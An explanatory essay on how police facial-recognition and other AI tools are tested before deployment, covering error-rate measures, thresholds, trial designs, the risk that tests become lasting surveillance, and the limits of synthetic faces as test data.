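# Testing Police AI Before Deployment Without Building New Surveillance

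## What a test of police AI measures

Police AI is software that uses machine learning to identify people, predict events, or analyse or write records for the police. Perrin (2026) lists tools that Canadian forces use or are exploring, including facial recognition, location-based predictive policing, automated licence plate readers, report-writing assistants, video analytics, social media monitoring, gunshot detection, data mining and probabilistic genotyping (software that assesses whose DNA may be in a mixed sample). The Policing Project's *How Policing Agencies Use AI*, an American explainer, also lists software meant to read emotions and detect deception.

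A police force that buys an AI tool needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and measuring this usually requires photographs, video or records of real people. Some of them agree to take part, but others are included without being asked, because they walked past a test camera or because testers copied their custody photographs. The difficulty is getting a trustworthy measurement without giving the police a new way to identify people.

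Facial recognition has the most published test evidence. British forces use it in three ways, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). Live facial recognition (LFR) compares faces in a live camera feed with a list of people the police are looking for and alerts officers to possible matches. Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches a stored image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, against a database after the event. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone and runs the search on the spot.

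### How a face search works

The probe image is the picture of the person the police want to identify. The software compares it with a reference database of stored faces, which in live use is a watchlist.

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2021), breaks a search into steps. The software finds the face in the image being searched, called the probe, and may clean the image up. It then extracts features that differ between people but stay fairly stable for any one person, and records them as a set of numbers called a template. Images too poor to give a usable template drop out at this point. The software compares the probe's template with the template of every face in the reference database and gives each pair a comparison score, which is higher for faces that are more alike. Any stored face that scores above a threshold becomes a candidate, and in live use the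 system sends officers an alert.

The score measures how closely two pictures resemble each other, not the probability that they show the same person, and a score of 55 from one company's software can't be compared with a score from another's. Matching is probabilistic, as Yeung and Li explain in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, so a "match" means only that the similarity score passed a threshold someone set beforehand, and an officer still has to decide whether to believe it.

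### Two error rates

A search is *mated* if the person in the probe image also has a picture in the reference database, and *non-mated* if not. A system can fail on either kind, and testers keep a separate rate for each:

TPIR = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches

FPIR = non-mated searches that return anybody ÷ all non-mated searches

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of listed people whom the system identifies, and the remainder are the people it misses. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches, meaning searches of people on no list, that wrongly return a match. In a street deployment, nearly everyone who walks past is on no list, so FPIR is the rate that matters to the general public.

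FPIR is meaningful only for systems that use a threshold. Some retrospective systems instead always return a fixed number of the closest faces, and for these the same standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), calls FPIR "not a meaningful metric". These systems return a best match for every probe, even when the person has never been in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether the top result of a search really is someone in the database, partly to reduce wrongful arrests.

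### Database size and the threshold

Each stored face is one more chance for a stranger to resemble somebody. Suppose that two pictures of different people score above the threshold with probability FMR, the false match rate. One comparison then stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, and all N comparisons in a search of N stored faces stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N, if the comparisons are independent. A false positive is the opposite case. In NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, the formula is therefore:

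FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small

With a false match rate of one in 100 million, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.018% for a watchlist of 18,000 faces and 0.18% for a watchlist of 180,000. FPIR stops growing in proportion to watchlist size once it is large, because it cannot exceed 100%. At 100 million faces, it is about 63%.

NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some of them hold FPIR constant as the database grows. False match rates differ with age, sex and country of birth, so a group's false positives depend on the software, on who is in the database and on how often the police search for members of that group.

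The threshold is the only setting an operator can change. Raising it removes false matches but also loses some true ones, because a wanted person who looks down or wears sunglasses may score no higher than a stranger who happens to resemble them. In Corsight's Apollo 4, which British police have had tested, each 3.5-point increase in the threshold roughly halves FPIR, while TPIR falls much more slowly.

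### From error rates to alerts

An officer looking at an alert would want to know what share of alerts are wrong. Neither rate gives that share, because it also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

Take an invented deployment in which 30,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. The rates come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by Britain's measurement institute: a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 0.017% at threshold 55. The expected numbers are:

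- correct alerts: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- false alerts: 29,990 × 0.00017 = 5.1

About five in 14 alerts (36%) are wrong, although the system wrongly flags only one passer-by in roughly 5,700. If only one wanted person had walked past, about 85% of the alerts would be wrong with the same software and settings.

The laboratory's rates at other thresholds show what the operator is choosing between in this deployment:

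| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR (watchlist of 18,000) | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 0.12% | 9.4 | 36 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.052% | 9.2 | 16 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.017% | 8.9 | 5 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.005% | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen in the test | 8.3 | near 0 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 loses less than one correct alert and avoids more than 30 false ones, so a high threshold seems worthwhile for this software. National police guidance is much looser. The National Physical Laboratory cites the College of Policing's suggestion that FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system that only just met that limit would produce 30 false alerts in this example and about nine correct ones.

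These figures depend on the assumption that FPIR is proportional to watchlist size. The laboratory tested with a watchlist of 180,000 and divided the resulting FPIR by ten to get the rate for 18,000. If Corsight's software were among the minority whose FPIR stays constant regardless of watchlist size, the deployment would produce about 51 false alerts at threshold 55 instead of five.

Two recent London pilots show how the crowd can affect the share of alerts that are false. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations, with one false alert and no correct ones. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in Croydon,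 also with one false alert, but that the force made an arrest every 35 minutes of operation. The two pilots had almost the same false alert rate per face scanned, but very different rates per alert, since the only alert at the stations was wrong. Police tend to publish the rate per face. In BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces, but an officer cannot tell from that rate alone how far to trust an alert.

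### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

The alert counts from the station pilot do not show whether nobody on the watchlist came through or some did and the cameras missed them. Whether a test can show this depends on its design, and ISO/IEC distinguish three designs.

A *technology evaluation* runs an algorithm on stored images or video. Because the data stay fixed, anyone who holds them can repeat the test exactly or use it on a newer product. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, ran Corsight's software on footage from 2022. The results hold for the people and conditions in that footage and may not carry over to others. This is why the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police wanted more than NIST's laboratory results. According to Science & Technology in Policing, they already knew their algorithm was good and wanted to see how it performed in operational conditions.

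A *scenario evaluation* tests the whole system, including the camera, in a setting that imitates the real one. Recruited subjects walk past the camera, and the testers know who each subject is and when they passed. Other testers can repeat the result only as far as they can recreate the scene.

An *operational evaluation* measures the system in real use on whoever happens to be present. Only this design captures the real crowd, light and weather, but it also makes it hardest to tell which of the system's results are correct. NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, a set of slides on the standard, explains that for systems that accept or reject a person's claimed identity, counting rejections is easy, but working out how many were mistakes takes extra observation or controls. The problem is worse for live facial recognition. Yeung and Li point out that when the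 police look for real suspects, they cannot count the people on the watchlist who passed without triggering an alert. A purely operational trial therefore yields no TPIR.

Testers can combine the designs, for instance by sending recruited subjects through a real crowd. This lets them measure the TPIR, but it requires filming the crowd.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A system can be accurate and still do little for policing. Yeung and Li distinguish *functional performance*, how well the software does its specific task, from *operational effectiveness*, whether using it achieves something the police need. Live facial recognition is operationally effective only if officers notice the alert, find the person in a moving crowd, check who it is and act within the law. The ISO/IEC standard covers only error rates and speed. It leaves cost and benefit, human factors and compliance with privacy rules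 to other kinds of test.

Users' impressions are not a reliable way to measure whether a tool is useful. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* reports that early adopters of AI report writing described large time savings. Two studies that assigned the tool at random did not find them, even though officers and supervisors believed they were saving time. Arrest counts are also a poor measure on their own. The Croydon figure does not show how many of the same people officers would have found without the cameras. Finding out would require a comparison with similar places or periods that had no cameras.

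What a test measures affects privacy because different questions need different data. A police force can measure whether software recognises a face by testing it on volunteers. That test cannot show whether the software helps to catch wanted people, so a force that wants to find out has a reason to run the system on the public.

### Why the tests need data about people

Even testing accuracy alone takes a good deal of personal data. To mark a search as right or wrong, the tester must know who is in the probe image and whether that person is in the database. This knowledge, called the *ground truth*, normally consists of faces with identities attached, as does a working police database.

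The faces must also be varied, because an average can hide poor results for one group. At threshold 50, with the full watchlist of 180,000, the National Physical Laboratory found an FPIR of 0.52% for all subjects together, 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. Results also vary with conditions. At threshold 55, TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. More Black subjects attended on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the others, which contributed to the differences in TPIR that the laboratory observed between demographic groups. ISO/IEC ask for test subjects who resemble the population on which the system will be used, and warn that a call for volunteers can leave some groups, such as people with disabilities, under-represented.

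The rarer an error is, the more trials a test needs. Under the Rule of 3, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3/n. Showing that FPIR is no higher than 0.017% would therefore take about 17,600 independent trials with no false matches. Measuring the rate takes more trials, because the Rule of 30 requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At a rate of 0.017%, that means about 176,000 independent trials.

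In the laboratory test, 401 people walked past the camera just under 4,000 times in total. The test used a watchlist ten times larger than the one of interest, which makes false matches ten times as common if they rise in proportion to watchlist size. Even so, it produced only seven false matches at threshold 55, all from three people. The measured rate was 0.17%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the five false alerts in the hypothetical deployment could easily be one or nine.

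More walkers would narrow that range. More stored faces would also narrow it, up to a point, and they cost far less to add. The laboratory's 180,000 extra faces came from police custody photographs. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested search algorithms mainly on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, far more than anyone could recruit as volunteers.

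## When a test becomes surveillance

A police force that films a street to test its cameras intrudes on everyone who walks past. What it keeps after the test determines whether it has also gained a lasting means of surveillance. *Surveillance infrastructure* means data, equipment and authority that let the police identify or track people without their consent, and that remain after the occasion they were set up for.

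The ability to conduct face surveillance matters even if nobody uses it, because a city that has it needs only a change of policy to start scanning. Chicago's police insisted that they did not use face surveillance, but the city had paid for years to acquire and maintain the capability, according to America Under Watch, a 2019 report on American cities.

Some tests intrude on people's privacy only while they run. Suppose the police put a camera on a lamppost for an afternoon, compare each passing face with a list, discard the results and take the camera down. This still interferes with people's privacy. Yeung and Li report that in *Bridges*, a privacy campaigner's case against South Wales Police, both courts held that live facial recognition in public interferes with the right to private life. But after the test, the police cannot identify anyone they could not identify before. Leaving the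 camera up or storing the footage would give them a new way to identify people.

*Function creep* is the later use of data or equipment for something other than its original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks small, but the system ends up doing a different job, which people might have opposed if asked. Koops adds that the term is pejorative, so using it invites an argument about whether the change was acceptable.

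A Dutch case shows how a test can become surveillance. In 2011 the tax authority contacted company-car drivers who had declared that they would drive less than 500 private kilometres a year. It had compared their names with records from number-plate cameras, which had recorded their cars in places such as an IKEA car park on a Sunday. Pekárek, Roosendaal and Sluijs (2013), in *Surveillance as a Service?*, point out that the authority did this before it had seen any driver's trip log or had any proof of fraud.

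Equipment can change purpose too. At least one British force has discussed running facial recognition on live video from officers' body-worn cameras, according to *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026). Kornweitz, in *Function creep*, treats such changes as normal for algorithmic systems, because their makers build them to serve many functions. If that is right, good intentions are not enough to ensure that test data is used only for testing.

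### Five questions to ask of a test

1. **Whom does the test capture without consent?** A volunteer can ask what will happen to the pictures and decide to stay away. A passer-by may never learn that there was a test.
2. **What identifiable data does it gather or keep?** A count of alerts identifies nobody. Footage of a crowd has no names attached, but a force with retrospective facial recognition can search those faces against its own database and find the names.
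3. **Can the police use the data for policing?** The same pictures pose much less of a threat in a laboratory that may not hand them over than on a police server.
4. **Do officers act on the output?** A false match in a spreadsheet is a statistic. During one of the London trials that Yeung and Li studied, a false match led five plain-clothes officers to descend on a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform.
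5. **What remains afterwards?** Cameras, footage and permission to carry on can all survive a test. Number-plate cameras around the English town of Royston show what keeping data means for the people in it. The police there kept plate pictures for two years, according to campaigners' complaint to the regulator, while a comparable Canadian system kept its data for 72 hours. Pekárek and colleagues call such a store a liability on the future of every driver in it, since nobody can know what the police will later want it for.

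A test that records people without their consent is intrusive, but it creates surveillance infrastructure only if the police can still use what it produced after the test ends.

### The argument that adequate testing creates surveillance

The need for realistic tests suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. The police must test a system in conditions like those in which they will use it.
2. Those conditions include identifiable people who have not consented.
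3. Capturing or holding these people's data for a test gives the police a capability they lacked.
4. So adequate testing creates that capability.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, make a related argument about decision-making software in general. To check whether software treats groups equally, a tester usually has to know who belongs to which group, and most efforts to collect that information tie it to individuals at some stage. The risks they list include "the expansion of surveillance infrastructure in the name of fairness". They conclude that collectors should confront these risks before and during collection, not that nobody should collect such data.

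The four-step argument is valid if its premises hold for every adequate test. Each of them holds for some tests and fails for others.

There are good reasons to test police software under realistic conditions. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, points out that testing laboratories do not have the same database that a local force searches. They also cannot account for the full range of poor images that officers submit, or for the trouble officers have in choosing among possible matches. But a test has to resemble real use only in the ways that affect the result. If dim light and a steep camera angle cause the software to miss people, testers can reproduce both in a hall. Software that fails on good photographs does not need a street test, because rejecting a product takes less evidence than adopting it.

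This objection is stronger when a test measures accuracy than when it measures usefulness. Testers can stage bad lighting, but they can't reproduce the chance that a wanted person walks past, or the judgement of an officer who has to find that person in a real crowd. Even when testing accuracy, they may overlook a condition that matters.

Testing facial recognition on a real street means scanning people who have not consented. A test can avoid this by using recruits to play both the wanted people and the strangers, since a stranger is anyone whose face is not in the database. Consent can also improve the measurement, because recruits can report their own ethnicity. Testers need to know each person's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and Andrus and Villeneuve expect people's own answers to give the most accurate labels. In the London trials, according to Yeung and Li,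 the police had to guess the ethnicity of people who triggered alerts.

Measuring rare false matches requires many participants, who are hard to recruit because many people will not share sensitive details unless they get something in return or believe in the purpose. For most measurements, then, the second premise is a claim about cost. It comes closer to a claim about necessity when the police want to study people who would never volunteer, such as those avoiding arrest.

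A test can intrude on people's privacy without giving the police a surveillance capability they lacked, so intrusion alone doesn't show that the test has built surveillance infrastructure. If an outside body films a crowd, scores the software on the footage and then deletes the footage, the police learn the error rate but gain no new way to identify anyone. If the test uses photographs that the police already hold and search, they had the capability before the test began.

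The answer then depends on whether the separation and deletion actually happen. Rules about who may use a database can loosen over time. France created its national DNA database for people convicted of extremely serious crimes, such as the murder of a child accompanied by rape or torture, and by 2018 it held nearly three million profiles, according to research that Yeung and Li cite. StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* reports that in February 2026 Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner warned against relying on self-regulation and voluntary standards to protect human rights. Testers also have a legitimate reason to keep footage, because they can run next year's software on it and compare the results. The third premise therefore fails if someone other than the police can enforce the limits, but it is hard to dismiss otherwise.

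Even if these objections are right, a police force that wants to know whether live facial recognition helps it catch wanted people has to run the system on the public, with officers ready to respond. During the trial, the force has the capability it is testing.

### Whether to test at all

Refusing to test does not protect anyone if the police use the system anyway. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a familiar cycle in which an organisation deploys software, people expose egregious discrimination, and the developers patch it. With facial recognition, the person who discovers the fault may be under arrest. Police forces say they treat a match only as a lead. However, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, describes *Washington Post* reporting that officers routinely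 arrest the most likely match without investigating first.

The law can also require evidence. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police could not rely on the developer's unsupported assurance that its training data were diverse enough, and that the force had therefore failed in its duty under equality law. Tests sometimes lead companies to withdraw products. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes how audits that uncovered racial bias put pressure on companies selling facial recognition to the police. Several major companies stopped these sales in June 2020, after researchers, protesters and their own employees pressed them to.

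Guariglia draws a different lesson from the wrongful arrests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants a ban on police use of face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not". Better accuracy even strengthens this objection in one respect, because software that never confused two people would make it easier to track everyone. On this view, a good test result is harmful because it makes a question about political freedom look like a question about error rates.

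There is evidence that test results are used this way. The ACLU notes that vendors routinely cite their scores when marketing to government agencies. Yeung and Li worry about "show trials" used to legitimise a technology, and observe that the Metropolitan Police announced permanent use in January 2020 without referring to the findings of its own trials. *England*, an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, predicts that figures like the Croydon pilot's single false alert will make objections based on bias less convincing, while leaving open whether the use is justified. It also notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

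In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. His argument offers a justification for the technology but does not address its accuracy. Someone who accepts it still has to decide how many people the police may scan, and for which crimes.

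*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an audit can be grounds for halting a deployment but cannot by itself justify one. This sensible rule keeps the main benefit of testing, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because a police force or vendor can advertise a pass whatever the auditors intended. People who think the police should never have the system have good reason to want that decided before any street trial, since the trial itself gets people used to the cameras.

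### Four invented tests

The five questions give quite different answers for tests that might all go by the same name:

| | Volunteers in a closed hall | The same volunteers on a filmed street | A police archive copied to an outside laboratory | A "trial" with a real watchlist and arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured without consent | Nobody | Passers-by | People in the archive | Passers-by and people on the watchlist |
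| Identifiable data | Volunteers' photographs and video | The same, plus the crowd's faces | A second copy of the photographs and identities | Face scans, the watchlist, records of alerts and stops |
| Usable for policing | Only if the police obtain it | Yes, if the police hold the footage | The original already was | Yes |
| Officers act on the output | No | No | No | Yes |
| What remains | Nothing, if the testers delete the data | Any footage or cameras the police keep | The laboratory's copy, until it deletes it | Police records, and often the cameras and permission to continue |

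Testing in the hall creates no surveillance infrastructure as long as the volunteers' pictures stay out of police databases. If the force later added the pictures to the database it searches for suspects, that would be function creep, and the volunteers' consent to the test would not cover it.

Moving the volunteers to a street lets the testers use real light and a real crowd, but the system also scans passers-by. How much this intrudes on their privacy depends on the design. If the system compares each face with a watchlist made up only of volunteers and immediately discards everyone else's data, the intrusion is brief. If the police keep the video to check errors or test the next version, they have a record of who was on that street and when, which they can search later for reasons unrelated to the test.

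Copying the archive gives another organisation people's photographs and creates a second place from which they could leak. The copy alone does not let the police identify anyone new. That changes if the laboratory sends back something the force lacked, such as links between records of the same person under different names, or templates that make an unsearchable collection searchable.

A trial with a real watchlist is a police operation from its first day, even if it catches nobody. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that British Transport Police began a six-month pilot at London Bridge on 11 February 2026 to find people wanted for serious offences, with an officer reviewing each possible match before deciding whether to intervene.

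The Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot of live facial recognition in Croydon led to 173 arrests, and the force then planned to put cameras in the West End and Soho, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). SC Media describes the cameras as temporarily mounted, whereas Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) calls them permanent. Either way, the force's ability to scan the public has outlasted the pilot and is spreading to new places. Inside Croydon dates the first trial there to 2023. In November 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, was still only promising a law to limit the technology, and said she would not expect the police to use it to pursue an unpaid parking fine, for example.

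## Testing with artificial faces

Synthetic data are artificially generated faces or records that stand in for those of real people. A police force that could test facial recognition on synthetic faces would not have to film passers-by or copy custody photographs. This works only if the faces really belong to nobody and the software makes the same mistakes on them as on real faces. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that neither fully holds.

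### How a generator makes a person

Developers train a face generator on a large collection of photographs until it can turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Different lists produce different faces, and a small change to a list changes the face slightly. Once testers find the change that turns the head, they can apply it to any invented person to show the same face from several angles. Newer generators can also take a written description, or a numerical code for an identity, and produce images of that person in many settings. Testers can build large sets this way; the evaluation in *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) used two images each of about 100,000 invented people, with control over expression, lighting and head pose.

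Testers rarely have this control with real photographs. If the darker-skinned people in a collection are also in worse light, a tester cannot tell whether skin tone or lighting caused the errors. With a generator, the tester can change the skin tone while keeping the lighting the same. Anyone can blur a real photograph or lower its resolution, so a generator is useful for varying things like pose, age and skin tone.

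The drawback is that an invented person has no true identity to check against. A generator that changes the lighting may also alter the face a little, making it unclear whether the two pictures still show one person. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) relied on people to decide, collecting 555,000 human judgements on 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and on the individual faces in them. They found that three public recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

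### Poor images of the kind police search with

Police often run facial recognition searches on stills from poor cameras, but most published accuracy figures come from good photographs. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) used artificial faces to measure how much image quality affects facial recognition. They made 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a generator trained on 70,000 pictures from Flickr, and used other software to label each face by sex, race and age.

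For each run, they drew a database of 167 faces that roughly matched the racial make-up of the United States and searched it with 167 probe images, 83 of people in the database and 84 of people who were not. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution gradually, one at a time, and repeated the exercise 256 times with ArcFace, an open-source face recogniser.

Missed matches became more common as picture quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches mostly became less common and peaked near the original quality, probably because degrading a picture also removes accidental resemblances. This is a problem for investigators, who are least likely to doubt a match from a clear picture. At their worst, misses were about 20 times as common as false matches. Black people, particularly Black women, tended to get more false matches, and white men often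 got the fewest. Black and Asian women also had more misses. As quality fell, the gap between groups narrowed for false matches and widened for misses.

The design makes the software look more accurate than it would be in police use. Each probe of a listed person is an edited copy of the picture in the database, so the two share an expression, a hairstyle and an age, unlike a custody photograph and a shop camera's still from three years later. The database also has only 167 faces, less than a hundredth as many as a watchlist of 18,000, and a small database keeps false matches rare. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that even in the worst conditions facial recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, but an experiment this easy can't support that conclusion.

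The group differences are less certain too. Only about 5% of the usable faces were Black, according to labelling software that the researchers assumed made no errors. They also used a generator setting that pulls every face towards the average, which reduces variety. They changed one thing at a time, whereas a real still is often dark, blurred and taken from above all at once.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic comparison

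Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used synthetic faces on a larger scale and checked the results against real ones. Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where the question is how strongly a similarity score supports the claim that a suspect is the person in a picture. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio:

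LR = probability of this score if the images show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if both images show the same person than if they show different people. The odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, so a ratio of 1,000 does not mean that those odds are 1,000 to one.

To turn scores into likelihood ratios, a laboratory must calibrate them using many pairs whose identities it knows. Calibration can be wrong for one group while looking fine overall. Suppose a certain score occurs in 50% of same-person pairs and 0.05% of different-person pairs in a mixed population, a ratio of 1,000. If 0.1% of different-person pairs in the suspect's ethnic group have that score, the right ratio is 500, and the court hears that the evidence is twice as strong as it is.

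Geradts wrote descriptions of people of both sexes from 18 ancestry groups and five age bands, and generated a passport photograph for each. After removing pictures that did not fit their description and people who looked too much alike, he had 4,991 invented people. An image editor placed each of them in 13 everyday scenes. Geradts degraded these images to resemble CCTV stills with faces 64 or 32 pixels wide, and also simulated video from six kinds of camera. He then tested eight recognition systems, including a commercial product in forensic use, on 689,484 pairs.

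The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. But on CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and almost absent for European faces. A single calibration for all groups therefore overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2.1 and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.6, relative to the average group. The commercial system's default setting also failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces, so a tester who kept that default would have unknowingly excluded the hardest cases.

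How far could the generator itself be responsible? Geradts repeated part of the test with a second generator and ran open-source recognisers on two collections of real faces with known identities, BFW and RFW. The table converts his results into the factor that separates the most overstated group from the most understated one:

| Faces | Gap between the extreme groups |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, main generator | 5 to 9 times |
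| Synthetic, same descriptions, second generator | 2.3 to 3 times |
| Real, BFW (800 people) | 6 to 15 times |
| Real, RFW (4,000 people) | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

The comparison is rough, because the real collections have only four groups and the synthetic set has 18. Still, the errors were in the same direction. In both real collections the evidence was too strong for Indian faces and too weak for white ones, although the results for Asian faces differed. The size of the gap depended on which faces Geradts used, and he concludes that synthetic faces should not be used to calculate the figure for a real case.

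Generators make some groups too uniform. Geradts had to discard 70% of one generator's West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of its Northern European ones. People who look alike produce false matches, so a tester could mistake a fault in the generator for a fault in the recogniser. Discarding near-duplicates may not have solved this. Geradts reports that each remaining person's nearest neighbour scored 0.85 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical, which seems inconsistent with having removed everyone above 0.5.

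One calibration on synthetic images did work well on real ones. Geradts calibrated the commercial system on synthetic CCTV stills and applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. It gave misleading evidence in 0.5% of pairs, the same rate as when it was calibrated on the real images. But those 130 people were mostly Croatian, and he picked this method after comparing several, so the result needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

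### Whether the faces belong to nobody

A face generator can reproduce the faces of real people in its training photographs, which researchers call *identity leakage*. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for leakage in six synthetic datasets. They used a face recognition model to compute a template for every synthetic image and every real photograph in the generator's training set, then ranked the synthetic-real pairs by similarity. They inspected the 1,500 closest pairs by eye and reported a leak only where several observers agreed.

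They found leaked faces in all six collections. Some were slightly altered copies of a photograph, and others showed the same person in a new pose or light. The inspection was necessary because high scores also came from pairs of small children, whom recognition software confuses, and from pictures with no face in them. The makers of one collection, DCFace, had already deleted images that scored too close to a real one, but leaks remained. In some other collections, however, the worst leaks may be confined to a few images that are easy to filter out, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a survey of synthetic collections.

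A high similarity score is weak evidence of leakage by itself. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) applied the usual score-based check to nine collections of synthetic faces. In every collection, all or nearly all the images "matched" somebody in CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,000 web photographs, even when the generator had never used that set. They call this phantom leakage.

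The size of the database explains this. At the threshold used, one in 1,000 pairs of different people counted as a match, so an artificial face would match about 490 of the roughly 490,000 photographs by chance.

Their alternative measure, Scaled Overlap, is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen invented person is closer to their nearest real face than a randomly chosen real person is to the nearest other real face. They find the nearest faces by averaging the similarity scores of five recognisers. A value of 50 means the two groups are equally close to real faces, and a higher value points to leakage.

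Three of the nine collections exceeded 50: IDNet (57), SFace2 (69) and CemiFace (93). In CemiFace, five of the 55 images of each invented person were photographs of a real person. CemiFace still scored about 89 without them. This leak was easy to overlook because the real faces came from a second collection, which CemiFace's makers had used to steer the generator towards particular identities. CemiFace scored only 44 against the generator's own training photographs.

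Scaled Overlap is an average over a whole collection, so a collection can score well even if it contains a few copied people. DCFace scored no more than 45, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel easily found leaked faces among its 100 closest pairs. A careful check therefore needs to include both the average and the closest pairs, and to cover every collection used to build the generator.

Geradts's check falls short of that. He compared his invented passport photographs with 69,719 real faces from other sources and found a highest similarity of 0.835, which he notes is lower than the similarity between two passport photographs of one person. But elsewhere in the study he treated 0.75 as the mark of a near-duplicate. His search also could not find a copy of a photograph that exists only in the generator's training data, and the makers of recent generators often do not disclose that data.

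Synthetic faces can also reveal where they came from. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic collection, and tried to identify the training data from each recogniser's output. They identified the synthetic collection every time, and in six cases also a real collection it came from. This exposes a collection rather than a person, and it applies to recognisers trained on synthetic faces, so it matters less when a force only uses the faces for testing.

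An older technique, using computer graphics software to build a face from a three-dimensional model, avoids most of these problems. It gives fine control over the face's features and, according to *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), avoids the privacy concerns of generators that rely on images of real people. But the models still require source data. DigiFace-1M, a well-known collection of such faces, draws its identities from 511 head scans.

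### Synthetic faces as filler

Testers add extra faces, called filler, to bring a database up to a realistic size. The National Physical Laboratory used custody photographs for this. Generators can make enough synthetic faces to use as filler instead, so testers would not need photographs of real people for that purpose. It is much less clear whether synthetic filler would give the right false positive rate.

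False matches come from the few most similar pairs of faces. At threshold 55, the laboratory's result corresponds to about one false match in 100 million comparisons. A synthetic set could have the same average similarity as a set of real faces but contain too few of these look-alikes, which would make the software appear safer than it is.

In *Fast Face Image Synthesis with Minimal Training*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2018) compared real and synthetic filler faces by searching for 82 real people in databases padded with up to 100,000 extra faces. Synthetic faces made the task harder, but real ones made it harder still. The researchers attributed this to the synthetic faces' uniform black backgrounds and neutral expressions, which current generators can avoid.

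More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues found that synthetic collections generally lack pairs at the top of the similarity range. The exceptions came from generators trained on the same real photographs used for the comparison, which they interpret as memorisation. So far, the realism that filler needs has tended to come with leakage. A better generator might still produce look-alikes without copying anyone, since unrelated people do sometimes look alike.

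If the probes are synthetic as well, the error can go the other way. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, set match thresholds intended for border checks using pairs of invented people, then tested them on real people. The invented people resembled each other too much, so the thresholds were too strict. A threshold meant to let through 0.1% of impostors let through only 0.0007% in one set of real photographs taken under controlled conditions.

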